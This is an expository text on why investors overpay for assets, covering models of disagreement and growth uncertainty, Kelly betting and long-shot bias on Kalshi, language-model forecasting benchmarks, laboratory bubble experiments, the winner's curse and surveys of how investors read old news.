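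### Disagreement

Prices can be too high even if investors are right on average, as Edward Miller explained in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, but one who thinks it is too expensive, and doesn't own any, can profit only by selling short. This means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. Lenders charge a fee and may ask for their shares back, and the possible loss has no limit because a share price can keep rising. Where selling short is difficult, pessimists mostly stay away, so their opinion has little effect on the price.

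Suppose a company has 100 shares and 1,000 investors each want one. Their estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between $50 and $150, so the average is $100. The 100 most optimistic investors buy the shares, and the price is $140, the estimate of the least optimistic among them. If the average estimate is correct, all 100 buyers have overpaid.

More disagreement makes the overpricing worse. If opinions range from zero to $200, the average stays at $100 but the price rises to $180. A new technology would widen disagreement, since nobody has much evidence about it. The price can also fall without any bad news. If the founders of the first company sell 200 more shares, 300 buyers are needed instead of 100, and the price drops from $140 to $120.

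In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong added a reason for investors to pay more than they think a share is worth, which is that they may be able to resell it to someone more optimistic. In their model, two groups of investors see the same information, but each trusts a different part of it too much, so they come to disagree, and which group is more optimistic changes over time. Neither group can sell short. Suppose both groups value a share at $100 today, and next year each will value it at either $120 or $80, with equal chances and independently of the other. The owner can then sell to the more optimistic group. Both groups will value it at $80 only one time in four, so the share will sell for $120 three times in four and for $110 on average. Ignoring delay and risk, buyers will pay $110 today for a share that both groups value at $100.

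Buyers pay the extra $10 in the hope of reselling to someone more optimistic. This produces heavy trading, because shares change hands whenever the other group becomes the more optimistic one. A steep boom with little trading would therefore be evidence against Scheinkman and Xiong's explanation.

Both models depend on shares being hard to sell short, but shares in the largest companies are usually easy to borrow. The models also assume that investors never ask why others disagree. If Miller's 100 owners realised that they were the most optimistic tenth of the market, they might lower their bids, which would reduce the overpricing.

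### Fair prices for uncertain growth

Uncertainty about growth can also justify a high price. By the Gordon formula, a share with a $2 dividend and a 7% discount rate is worth $67 if its dividends are certain to grow by 4% a year. If investors instead think 2% and 6% growth are equally likely, the share is worth $120, the average of its $40 value at 2% growth and its $200 value at 6%. Expected growth is still 4%, but the share is worth more because fast growth adds far more to its value than slow growth takes away.

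A buyer who pays $120 for this share has an even chance of losing two thirds of the money, even if the company keeps growing. The buyer has still not made a mistake. Pástor and Veronesi applied this idea to the internet boom in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), arguing that a high but plausible degree of uncertainty could justify the prices at the peak. Such uncertainty should also make prices more volatile, because each new piece of evidence matters more, and Nasdaq shares were unusually volatile.

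The effect can be very large. In the 2009 model by Pástor and Veronesi, the ratio of a new-technology company's market value to its capital contains the factor

e^(½A²σ²)

where σ measures the uncertainty about how much the technology will raise yearly output per dollar of capital, and A grows with the time that remains for the gain to build up. With their standard settings, σ is four percentage points and A is about 26 when the technology appears, so uncertainty alone makes the company worth 1.7 times as much. With σ at eight points, the factor is about nine. A modest change in something that nobody can observe directly can thus account for almost any price, which makes this explanation hard to refute by looking at prices alone.

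The explanation that buyers priced the uncertainty fairly is easier to refute by looking at the returns on many such shares. If it is right, buyers should earn a normal return as a group, whereas they should do worse if they overreacted or forgot their competitors.

### When a company's own risk becomes everyone's risk

Uncertainty raises the price only while it concerns a small part of the economy. Pástor and Veronesi's main contribution in 2009 was to work out what happens as the technology spreads.

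In one model, an economy runs for thirty years with a single investor, who represents everybody and dislikes risk. A new technology appears at the end of the first year and is equally likely to make capital more or less productive than the old one. The investor tries it on a small scale and learns from the results. After eight years, the investor decides whether to convert the whole economy, which costs a tenth of all capital and cannot be undone. Converting is worth the risk only if the investor by then expects a gain of about four percentage points over the old technology's average of 12%. Only about 2% of new technologies pass this test.

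Early on, the technology's failure would hurt only the small companies that use it. Once the technology is adopted, a disappointment would hurt those companies just when everyone is already poorer, so investors want a larger risk premium to hold them.

Good news about the technology therefore raises both expected profits and the chance of adoption, and a higher chance of adoption raises the discount rate. Shares in the new companies climb at first, when the effect on profits is larger, and fall close to the decision, when the effect of the discount rate is larger. Under the standard settings, a new-technology company is worth only about a fifth as much if the technology just passes the test as if it just fails. Companies that already use the technology gain nothing when others adopt it, and they become riskier to own.

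Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories. Across all of them, investors on average earned the return they had expected. In the few histories that ended in adoption, the new companies' market value relative to their capital rose and then, on average, took five years to fall from its peak to its lowest point. People who study only successful technologies therefore see repeated booms followed by crashes.

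Pástor and Veronesi compared their model with the internet boom, using the Nasdaq index to represent new companies and the older New York exchanges to represent the rest. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the beta of Nasdaq shares, which measures how strongly they move with the rest of the market, rose from 1 to 2. Volatility peaked in 2002, both indexes hit bottom that October, and American productivity then grew faster, as it should once a technology has spread. This evidence fits the model, but shares become more volatile in most crashes, whatever the cause.

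### Does the price fall need a deadline?

The eight-year deadline simplifies the mathematics. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which the investor can adopt the technology at any time, and reported very similar results. But Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that the share price in that version never falls.

The two sides looked at different quantities. Pástor and Veronesi showed that market value falls relative to the companies' capital, and Gutierrez and Ready confirm this. But the new companies earn high profits and reinvest all of them, so their capital grows quickly. If a company's capital doubles while its market value rises by half, the ratio between them drops by a quarter, but its shareholders are still 50% richer. When the adoption date can be chosen freely, shareholders in the successful technology gain until adoption.

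To explain why, Gutierrez and Ready compare two extreme prices: one for a technology that the economy will never adopt, and a much lower one for a technology that it adopts today. The actual price lies in between, according to when investors expect adoption. Roughly,

ln(price) ≈ ln(price if adopted today) + w × γA²σ²

where γ is the investor's aversion to risk and w is the part of the remaining time that will pass before the expected adoption date. If the economy will never adopt the technology, w is 1, and if it adopts it now, w is 0. For good news to cause a fall, it must bring the expected date forward by a great deal.

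Good news about a technology can lower its share price when the investor has a deadline for deciding whether to adopt it. Suppose six weeks remain and the chance of adoption is 40%. Good news worth a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity raises that chance to 60%. Under the standard settings, the higher expected profits add about 2% to the share price, but the higher risk premium takes off about 25%. Without a deadline, the investor adopts as soon as the expected gain crosses a threshold, which falls slowly over the years as the uncertainty shrinks. Good news at any stage then brings adoption only a little closer, so the extra risk enters the price gradually and the better profits always outweigh it.

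Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen other combinations of settings and found a price fall only in the version with a deadline. They could produce one under free timing only when a shock to profits faded by half in under six months, instead of the standard two years or so, the investor was two and a half times as averse to risk, and the technology was at least four standard deviations better than expected, which almost never happens. They claim only that the model doesn't normally produce a crash. Their reasoning implies that a fall would also be possible wherever small news can sharply change the expected date, which might happen with a real deadline, such as a vote on a law that would open a market.

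Their second objection is that if rising risk had caused the internet crash, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. Gutierrez and Ready tracked profits as a percentage of shareholders' capital for the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996. Both the profits analysts forecast and the profits the companies later reported fell along with share prices, long before mid-2002, when Pástor and Veronesi think the internet's adoption was complete. Pástor and Veronesi had themselves noted in 2006 that the profitability of Nasdaq companies fell by an unprecedented amount in 2000 and 2001.

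Falling profits rule out a crash caused by good news, but they do not show that buyers overpaid. Crowding predicts disappointing profits, because rivals cut prices and spend heavily to grow, and so does overreaction. But Pástor and Veronesi's 2006 account also predicts them, and in that account investors priced shares fairly given a wide range of possible outcomes, and one of the bad outcomes occurred.

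Gutierrez and Ready also looked at artificial intelligence, using the companies held by five large AI funds from October 2022 to December 2025. They cite a survey in which about 70% of firms were actively using AI, so economy-wide adoption looked likely but not yet certain. Under the 2009 model, AI shares should by then have been falling while profits rose, but both were rising. Gutierrez and Ready concede that nobody can measure the chance of economy-wide adoption precisely, so the comparison involves some judgement. They conclude that if the AI boom ends in a crash, the growing risk from widespread adoption is unlikely to be the cause.

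Their data stop before AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. Pástor and Veronesi describe prices falling while profits keep improving, so the first thing to check is whether AI companies' profits kept improving as their shares fell. Even if they did, this would not establish Pástor and Veronesi's explanation, because higher interest rates or doubts about how companies will pay for their data centres could produce the same pattern.

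## Betting and prediction markets, where the odds can be checked

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The event happens 85% of the time, and a buyer pays 90 cents. Out of a hundred such contracts, the buyer is right about 85 and gains 10 cents on each, but loses 90 cents on each of the other 15, for a total loss of $5, or 5 cents a contract.

Prediction markets sell contracts like this on elections, sports, inflation figures and much else. The best known are Polymarket and Kalshi. Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. A price of 90 cents implies a chance of about 90%, and traders usually learn the outcome within days or weeks. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of contracts that sold for about 90 cents and count how many paid out. Nobody could check the price of Ben's bicycle share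 this way, because a court would decide his patent case only once.

A contract's price is only roughly a probability, partly because buyers have to wait for their money. If safe interest is 5% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about 95 cents. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes earlier research on the InTrade exchange, where prices more than ten days before closing were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The wait could explain this mispricing, which disappeared as closing approached.

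### How fast a bettor's money grows

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything gives the highest average winnings but is certain to ruin the gambler eventually. Kelly looked instead for the stakes that make money grow fastest in the long run.

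If the bookmaker takes no cut, the prices of "yes" and "no" add up to $1. The gambler should then split all the money between the two sides according to their chances and ignore the odds. A bettor who puts the chance at b spends the fraction b on "yes" at price r, and the rest on "no". Because one "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, holding both amounts to keeping some cash back. The bet multiplies the bettor's money by b/r if the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − r) if it doesn't. If t is the true chance, the long-run growth rate is:

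growth per bet = D(t, r) − D(t, b)

D(t, q) = t × ln(t/q) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))

D is the relative entropy, which measures how far an estimate q is from the truth t. It is zero when they are equal and becomes very large when q is close to certainty and t is not. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) gives the result in this form, as the bookmaker's distance from the truth minus the gambler's, though Kelly wrote it differently.

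If an event has a 0.90 chance of happening and its market price is 0.92, a bettor who believes the chance is 0.95 and stakes by the Kelly rule will tend to lose money. Measured by relative entropy, the price is 0.0025 from the true chance and the belief is 0.0207 from it, so the bettor's money shrinks by about 1.8% a bet on average. It grows by 3.3% each time the event happens and falls by 37.5% each time it doesn't. After nine wins in ten bets, the bettor has 83 cents left of every dollar, and after 90 wins in a hundred, about 16 cents.

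This bettor rightly thought the event very likely, but the price was closer to the truth, and a forecaster has to be more accurate than the price to make money. A bettor who put the probability at 0.91 would also have thought the event very likely, but at 92 cents would on balance have bet against it and gained about 0.2% a bet.

### Long shots and favourites

Evidence from horse racing has long shown that gamblers overpay for long shots, the horses least likely to win, and underpay for favourites. They may enjoy risk and knowingly accept poor odds for the chance of a large win, or they may overestimate small chances. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, tested both explanations with a large new set of race data. They fitted each explanation to simple bets on the winner, then checked whether it also explained the prices of compound bets, such as the exacta,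 where the gambler must name the first two horses in order. Misjudged probabilities explained the prices better than love of risk.

Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias on Kalshi. They collected 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025, and recorded the last price of each day for up to ten days before closing, which gave 313,972 prices counting both "yes" and "no". Contracts with higher prices did pay out more often, but people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. A 5-cent contract has to pay out one time in twenty to break even, and a 60% loss means it pays out one time in fifty. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

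The average return was about −20%, even though one trader's loss is the other's gain, apart from fees. This is possible because the average gives every contract the same weight, whatever its price. Suppose a 5-cent "yes" pays out 2% of the time. Its buyers lose 60% on average, while buyers of the matching 95-cent "no" gain about 3%. The average of the two returns is −28%, although the two buyers together put in $1 and get $1 back.

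Fees explain little of the loss on long shots. During these years Kalshi charged only "takers", who accept offers posted by other traders, and the fee was about 7% of the stake on the cheapest contracts. "Makers", who post the offers, paid nothing and did better than takers, but both lost on long shots. In a model by Bürgi and colleagues, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances were enough to reproduce the pattern. They also saw some sign that the bias is shrinking. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no".

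Buyers of likely outcomes on Kalshi slightly underpaid, so a buyer who pays 90 cents for an 85% chance is not typical there. Those who overpaid were mostly backing unlikely events, so they were usually wrong about the event too. A young company with a small chance of becoming a giant is more like a long shot than a favourite, even if many people expect its industry to grow. Investors in Bordalo and colleagues' model put that chance at 9% when it is 1%, a mistake similar to that of gamblers on long shots. But nobody can count how often such companies pay out at each price.

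### Accuracy and profit

Economists usually judge a forecast by its average error. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, wondered why companies pay for professional forecasts when a naive model's error is often about as small. They calculated the profit a user could make from each forecast and found that it was only very weakly related to the forecast's error. *Professional economic forecasts* (1995) reports that in interest-rate markets, getting the direction right matters much more than the size of the error. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. A forecaster who predicted 4.9% and bet on a fall would lose money despite a small error, while one who predicted 6% and bet on a rise would make money despite a larger one.

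A more accurate forecast can also lose money on a yes/no contract. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance and a contract price of 50 cents. One forecaster puts the chance at 45% and another at 90%. The first is closer to the truth but buys "no" and loses 10 cents a contract on average. The second buys "yes" and gains 10 cents a contract on average.

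The size of the bets explains the apparent conflict with Kelly's result. If the 90% forecaster reinvested everything by Kelly's rule, the stakes would be far too large and the money would shrink by about 25% a bet. The rule works only if the bettor's probabilities are good. According to *KellyBench* (2026), Bill Benter, who bet on a large scale, staked only a fraction of what the rule prescribes because his estimates could be wrong. Players in a later laboratory experiment, who saw the next day's news in advance, also lost money by betting too much.

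With small bets and no reinvestment, the condition for a profit is easier to meet. A bettor who buys b − r contracts, and so bets more when the disagreement with the price is larger, earns on average:

(b − r)(t − r) = ½ × [(t − r)² − (t − b)² + (b − r)²]

The terms in the brackets are the squared error of the price, the squared error of the belief, and the squared gap between belief and price. If the belief is more accurate than the price, the average profit is positive. If it is less accurate, the average profit can still be positive when the gap is wide enough, as it is for the 90% forecaster. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, proved a version of this for any number of outcomes, with a deduction because large orders push the price up.

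Other ways of betting can turn an accurate forecast into a loss. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, three outcomes are priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and their true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. A forecaster estimates 61%, 39% and 0%, which is closer to the truth than the prices are, because the forecaster sees that the favourite is much too expensive. But if the forecaster bets only on the first outcome, which looks like the biggest bargain, the average loss is 5 cents a contract. An investor who rightly doubts today's leading company can lose in the same way by backing the wrong challenger.

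### Language models as bettors

Language models can make thousands of forecasts at little cost, so researchers have used them to compare accuracy with returns. Yang and colleagues run a test called Prophet Arena, which gives every model the same news and Kalshi prices and asks for probabilities. They scored 23 model versions on 1,367 events that ended by October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. They measured profit by betting an imaginary dollar on each contract, on whichever side was better value according to the model's forecast. The table ranks some of the models and includes the market's prices as a 24th forecaster.

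| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank for accuracy | Money back per $1 | Rank for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.94 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | $0.90 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.86 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.97 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.88 | 14 |

The rankings by accuracy and by return differ greatly. Across all 23 versions, their rank correlation is about 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. No version broke even, not even GPT-5, which was slightly more accurate than the market. Some of the difference is chance, since a few big wins on cheap contracts can decide the return. The margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's return was about 9 cents on the dollar, enough to move it from first place to the middle of the list.

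*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 12, 2026, and all of them lost between 16% and 31%. GLM-4.7 lost the least, even though it had the lowest share of profitable trades among positions closed early. The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last month. There, a version of Grok won 71% of its settled bets but lost 1.9%, while GLM-4.7 won only about 11% and almost broke even. A high win rate didn't guarantee a profit because returns also depended on the price and size of each bet. Accuracy did help, since models whose first bet on a market was more often right tended to end with more money, but six models over two months are too few to show how much.

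Newer models did better in Gu and colleagues' study, which used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on past Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Most models still lost money, but several that were more accurate than the market made a simulated profit when they bet in proportion to their disagreement with the price. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 39% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned 29%. About 12 points of each return came from being more accurate than the market, and Gemini earned more because its forecasts were further from the prices. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market and still returned 17%. The simulation assumed that bets never move the price. In a live test on Kalshi, Gemini 3 turned $200 into about $361 in 26 days, but leaving out its three best and three worst trades cuts the gain from 80% to 24%. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

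Training a model to predict better can reduce its profits. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. Its predictions improved but its trading returns fell, because the training rewarded correct predictions regardless of the size of the price moves.

Election forecasts must also beat the market's odds to make money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested forecasts by estimating what an investor would have earned by trading on them. No poll-based model would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the presidential contests. An investor who used Polymarket's prices as forecasts would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national contest but lost money on governors' races. The presidential gains came from closely linked results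 in one election, so they are weak evidence that Polymarket is generally more accurate.

### What does not carry over to shares

A trader who thinks a prediction contract costs too much can buy the other side and wait, because the contract pays $1 or nothing on a known date. Shares have no such date, so an investor who correctly judges a share too expensive may see its price rise for years.

Investors also never learn a share's true value the way traders learn who won an election. Even when they know what a company paid out, the present value of those payments depends on the discount rate, and reasonable investors choose different rates. Researchers can still compare the returns on many expensive shares, but shares tend to fall together, so their returns provide far fewer nearly independent tests than Kalshi's contracts on the weather, music charts and football.

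Kelly thought his theory might apply outside gambling wherever people can reinvest their profits and choose how much to stake. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) extends the mathematics to portfolios of risky assets. The growth an investor gives up still equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the ones that would make the investor's portfolio the best choice. Nobody knows the true probabilities for shares, so the result cannot show whether a particular investor overpaid.

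Shareholders also don't need to forecast better than the market to make money. In betting, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a bettor who agrees with the price can expect to break even before fees and lose money after them. Shareholders receive part of what companies earn, so an investor who buys at a fair price can expect a normal return without special insight, and needs better forecasts only to earn more than that.

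Prices can stay too high even without the limits on short selling that Miller blamed for overpricing. On Kalshi, a pessimist can buy "no" as easily as an optimist can buy "yes", yet long shots still cost too much. Pessimists may be put off because betting against a 5-cent contract means putting up 95 cents to gain at most 5.

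## Laboratory experiments and surveys of investors

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can decide what an asset will pay and tell the buyers in advance. If the buyers still pay too much, a wrong forecast of the payments can't be the reason. Overpayment is harder to measure in a betting market, where researchers need thousands of settled contracts to find out what a 90-cent contract was worth.

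### Trading an asset of known value

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, gave each trader some cash and some shares in an invented asset. The shares lasted 15 trading periods and paid a random dividend at the end of each one. Every trader knew the possible dividends and their odds. In a typical version the average dividend was 24 cents, so a share was worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start, $1.44 with six dividends left, and 24 cents in the last period. The experimenters announced the current value before each period. Traders took home their starting cash and dividends in real money, plus or minus what they gained or lost by trading.

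In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose far above the shares' value and then crashed. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 markets of this type in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*. First-time traders typically pushed prices to two or three times the shares' value. The boom lasted 10 or 11 of the 15 periods, and each share changed hands five or six times. In nearly all cases, the price fell back to the shares' value by the end.

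Uncertainty about the dividends doesn't explain the bubbles. When the experimenters replaced the random dividend with a fixed one, bubbles were not significantly smaller. In such a market, a share with six dividends left will pay exactly $1.44, so someone who buys it for $3 can profit only by reselling it. Letting pessimists sell short didn't shrink the bubbles much either, although Miller's argument implies that it should. Interest-free loans made first-time traders' bubbles considerably larger.

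Porter and Smith report that small business owners, company executives and securities dealers produced the same bubbles as students on their first attempt, and that one of the worst came from a group of business people in Tucson, Arizona. In another test, three graduate students who knew what to expect from reading the 1988 paper were allowed to sell short. Against first-time traders, they had sold as many shares as the rules allowed by period 11, but the bubble continued. They could keep prices near the shares' value only when the other traders had already been through one such market.

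Smith and colleagues also asked traders to predict the next period's average price, with a cash reward for the best forecaster. Early on, the traders expected prices to rise. Although they knew what the asset would pay, their average forecast of its price missed every jump and turning point.

Experience reduces the bubbles. In the basic version, shares changed hands 5.8 times on average among first-time traders, 3.0 times among people on their second market and 1.6 times among people on their third. The third group traded at close to the shares' value. The last two figures come from only four and three markets, respectively. The experienced traders had gone through the same boom with the same people, and investors in a new technology rarely get that kind of practice.

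The main objection is that some participants misunderstood the asset. Few things people buy lose a fifteenth of their original value on a fixed schedule. *Thar She Bursts* (Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl, 2012) compared markets where the value fell with markets where it stayed constant, and found serious mispricing when it fell. Prices ran too high when the traders' cash also grew relative to the value of the shares. A questionnaire showed that participants had expected the value to stay the same. When the experimenters described the shares as stock in a gold mine that would run out, the bubble disappeared.

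Baghestanian and Walker argue in *Thar She Blows Again* that confusion is not the full explanation, because bubbles return once traders have less to anchor their prices on. But if Kirchler and colleagues are right, the 1988 markets are weaker evidence of speculation than they seemed, and stronger evidence that buyers treat a value that is bound to change as permanent. Buyers of fast-growing companies can make a similar mistake by assuming that the growth will last, but no experimenter tells them the correct value every few minutes.

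### Paying people to forecast and paying them to trade

Using an asset with a constant value removes that source of confusion. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), in *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, put 144 people at the University of Amsterdam into 24 markets of six, each lasting 50 rounds. The asset paid 3.3 every round and savings earned 5%, so it was always worth 3.3/0.05, or 66. Participants knew the payment and the interest rate, but nobody told them the asset was worth 66.

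In eight markets, people only forecast the next price. A computer made the best trade for them given each forecast, and they earned up to about €22 for accuracy. In another eight, people chose how much to buy or sell and were paid according to their trading profits. In the last eight, they did both, and a coin toss decided which task they were paid for. Perfectly rational participants would have brought the price to 66 in all three groups.

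| Task | Average gap between price and value, in either direction | Average price compared with value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting only | 9.5% | 3.0% below |
| Trading only | 24.7% | 1.4% above |
| Both | 36.0% | 16.1% above |

No market settled reliably at 66, and in one the price reached 225. The forecasters' markets stayed significantly closer to the asset's value than the others. The difference between the other two groups could be due to chance.

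The people who did both tasks provide the clearest evidence, because Bao and colleagues could compare each person's trades with the same person's forecasts. The payment rule implied a best position:

units to hold = (forecast price + 3.3 − 1.05 × current price)/6

If the price is 60 and a participant expects 65, the asset should gain 5.3 more than savings would, and the best position is about 0.9 units. Participants had a calculator for the expected gain and a table of payoffs. Even so, 37 of the 48 did not trade as their own forecasts implied. Some sold when they expected a large gain. Members of a group often made similar forecasts but very different trades.

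The experiment therefore separates two mistakes, predicting badly and acting badly on a prediction, and both moved prices away from the asset's value. It is weaker evidence that people overpay, because the traders' prices were too high about as much as they were too low, and the 16% figure for the last group drops below 5% without the market that reached 225. Two markets settled below the asset's value, at about 40 and 50. At a price of 50, each unit paid 3.3 a round and cost only 2.5 in lost interest, yet the participants on average held almost none. Bao and colleagues suspect that some of them ignored the dividend and thought buying was profitable only if the price rose.

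### Too many entrants and the winner's curse

Cornell and Damodaran blame overpricing in big markets on investors who overrate their own company's chances. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had tested part of this idea in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with a known number of places. The highest-ranked entrants filled the places and shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. As a group, the entrants broke even if there were five more of them than places, and lost money if there were more than that.

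In some rounds players were ranked by chance, and in others by skill, such as answering trivia questions. More people entered when skill counted. The excess was largest in sessions whose volunteers had known beforehand that skill would matter, and there the entrants usually lost money as a group. Players knew the exact size of the market and predicted fairly accurately how many others would enter. They seem to have expected to beat the others, without considering that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

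This experiment is close to Damodaran's story of seven companies, but without the forecasting problem. Because the cost of entering was fixed, players couldn't bid it up, so the experiment shows crowding rather than high prices.

Suppose several people at an auction bid for a jar of coins worth $100, and each person's estimate of its value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of three averages $110 and the highest of seven averages $115. If everyone bids $12 less than their estimate, the winner gains $2 on average in a group of three and loses $3 in a group of seven. The winner tends to be the person who overestimated the most, which is called the winner's curse. Sensible bidders therefore bid further below their estimates when they have more rivals.

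*The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (John Kagel and Dan Levin, 1986) describes real-money auctions in which each item was worth the same to whoever won it, but each bidder had only a private, imprecise clue to that value. Experienced bidders made a profit in groups of three or four, but in groups of six or seven they bid more aggressively and lost money on average. Kagel and Levin then announced an extra clue to everybody. In theory, this should raise the price, because bidders who know more have less reason to be cautious. In the large groups it lowered the price, because the most optimistic bidders learned that they had overestimated the item's value.

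The losers in the large groups overpaid because they didn't consider that winning suggested their own estimate was too high. As a group, they weren't unlucky or badly informed. Some economists suspected that the telephone companies that bid for 3G licences in 2000 made the same mistake. This explanation applies less well to shares, because a buyer on a stock exchange can see the market price and doesn't need to outbid everyone else. It applies best when a few bidders compete for a whole company or a large stake in one.

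### Tomorrow's front page

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb claimed that an investor who received the news a day early would go bust within a year. Victor Haghani and James White, who run the investment firm Elm Wealth, tested a version of this claim in November 2023 with a game described in Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). The players were 118 young adults, most of them studying for graduate degrees in finance or business at selective American universities. Each started with $50 and saw 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one per year from 2008 to 2022, with all market prices blacked out.

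A player who saw Wednesday's front page, which reported Tuesday's events, could trade at Monday's closing prices and closed any positions at Tuesday's. Players could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds, with positions of up to 50 times their money. Two thirds of the days had either an employment report or a US central bank announcement.

The players called the direction right on 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. They were right on 56% of bond trades and 48% of share trades, but traded shares more often. Their average gain was 3.2%, which is not statistically different from zero, and one in six went bust. The players also sized their bets badly. On eight of the 30 possible trades, about two thirds of their bets were right, but they didn't bet more on those. On 30% of the days they traded, they took positions of more than 20 times their money. Elm Wealth calculates that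 with the same guesses and steady positions of six times their money in shares and eight times in bonds, they would have gained 10% on average and nobody would have gone bust.

Five veteran traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund and a head of trading at a major bank, did far better. They were right on 63% of their trades, skipped about a third of the opportunities, and bet heavily on a few. All five made money, with a median gain of 60% and an average gain of 130%. But they played without supervision, and Elm Wealth had chosen them for their success. They may also have recognised some of the days, having worked in markets during those years.

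Some of the younger players' recklessness made sense under the rules. Players were given their stake, could take home at most $100, and didn't have to pay any losses beyond the money they had, so those who only wanted to reach $100 had good reason to bet big. If Elm Wealth had counted the unpaid losses, the average return would have been zero.

The game also has little to do with deciding what a company is worth. It tests how well players predict the market's reaction to news within a day and how much they bet. That reaction depends on what investors had already expected, so a strong employment report can push share prices down if investors had hoped for a weaker one and lower interest rates. Nobody had to work out the profits that a share price requires, or wait ten years to see whether they arrived. Haghani and White had also just published a book on choosing how much to invest, and their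 firm manages other people's money, so they had an interest in finding that bet size matters.

The arithmetic behind their conclusion doesn't depend on that interest. In a follow-up published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Haghani, White and a colleague had language models play the game ten times each, starting with an imaginary $1 million. Claude and ChatGPT made money, while Gemini lost a lot, even though its trades had a positive average return. A stronger version of Gemini had an average daily gain equal to 0.16 times the typical size of its daily swings, and those swings were over 50% of its money. An investor's long-run growth is roughly

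growth per day ≈ average return − ½ × variance

With swings of exactly 50%, the average return is 8% and half the variance is 12.5%, so the money shrinks by about 4.5% a day. The model lost 47% of its money on average. All four models could explain the Kelly rule when given a coin-tossing game, but none applied it to shares and bonds.

### What investors make of old good news

Unlike these experiments, *Mental Models of the Stock Market* (Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart, 2024) asked people directly whether a company's good prospects make its shares a good purchase. It surveyed the public, private investors, professionals and finance academics in several countries. Participants read two short, four-week-old news items about Nike. In one, Nike had renewed an ordinary contract with a supplier, as everyone expected. In the other, Nike had surprised industry experts with a deal that would cut its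 raw material costs by 20%. Both announcements had received a lot of attention from traders at the time. Participants then imagined investing $1,000 in Nike today and said which case would give the higher return over the next 12 months, or whether the returns would be about the same. Other participants compared the ordinary item with bad news.

If four-week-old news is already priced in, a buyer should earn about the same in both cases. Of the 116 academics, 67% gave this answer for the good news and 76% for the bad news. The other groups mostly disagreed:

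| Group | People surveyed | Expected higher returns after old good news | Expected lower returns after old bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 2,434 | 65% | 76% |
| German public | 3,852 | 59% | 54% |
| US private investors | 408 | 75% | 81% |
| German private investors | 299 | 74% | 75% |
| US financial advisers and traders | 406 | 63% | 75% |
| German fund managers | 105 | 58% | 45% |

Some of these people could have had a good reason, such as believing that the market reacts too slowly to news and that part of the gain was still to come. To check, Andre and colleagues asked participants to explain their answers in their own words. Members of the public, private investors and financial advisers mostly talked about Nike's sales, costs and profit margins, and inferred higher returns directly from higher profits. So did 34% of the fund managers. The other fund managers mostly said that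 the price already reflected the news, or that the market had reacted too much or too little.

Experiments with American households then tested possible sources of the mistake. Reminding people that traders had reacted and the price had changed made no difference, and neither did walking them through the formula for a return, in which a higher purchase price lowers the result. Explaining how expected profits get into share prices reduced the proportion expecting higher returns by 17 percentage points. People knew that the price had moved, but not that the move could cancel out the benefit of the good news. In an interview for ECONtribute's *Good news, false expectations* (2026), a press release on the published study, Schirmer said of private investors, "What they don't think about is how much these shares cost to buy".

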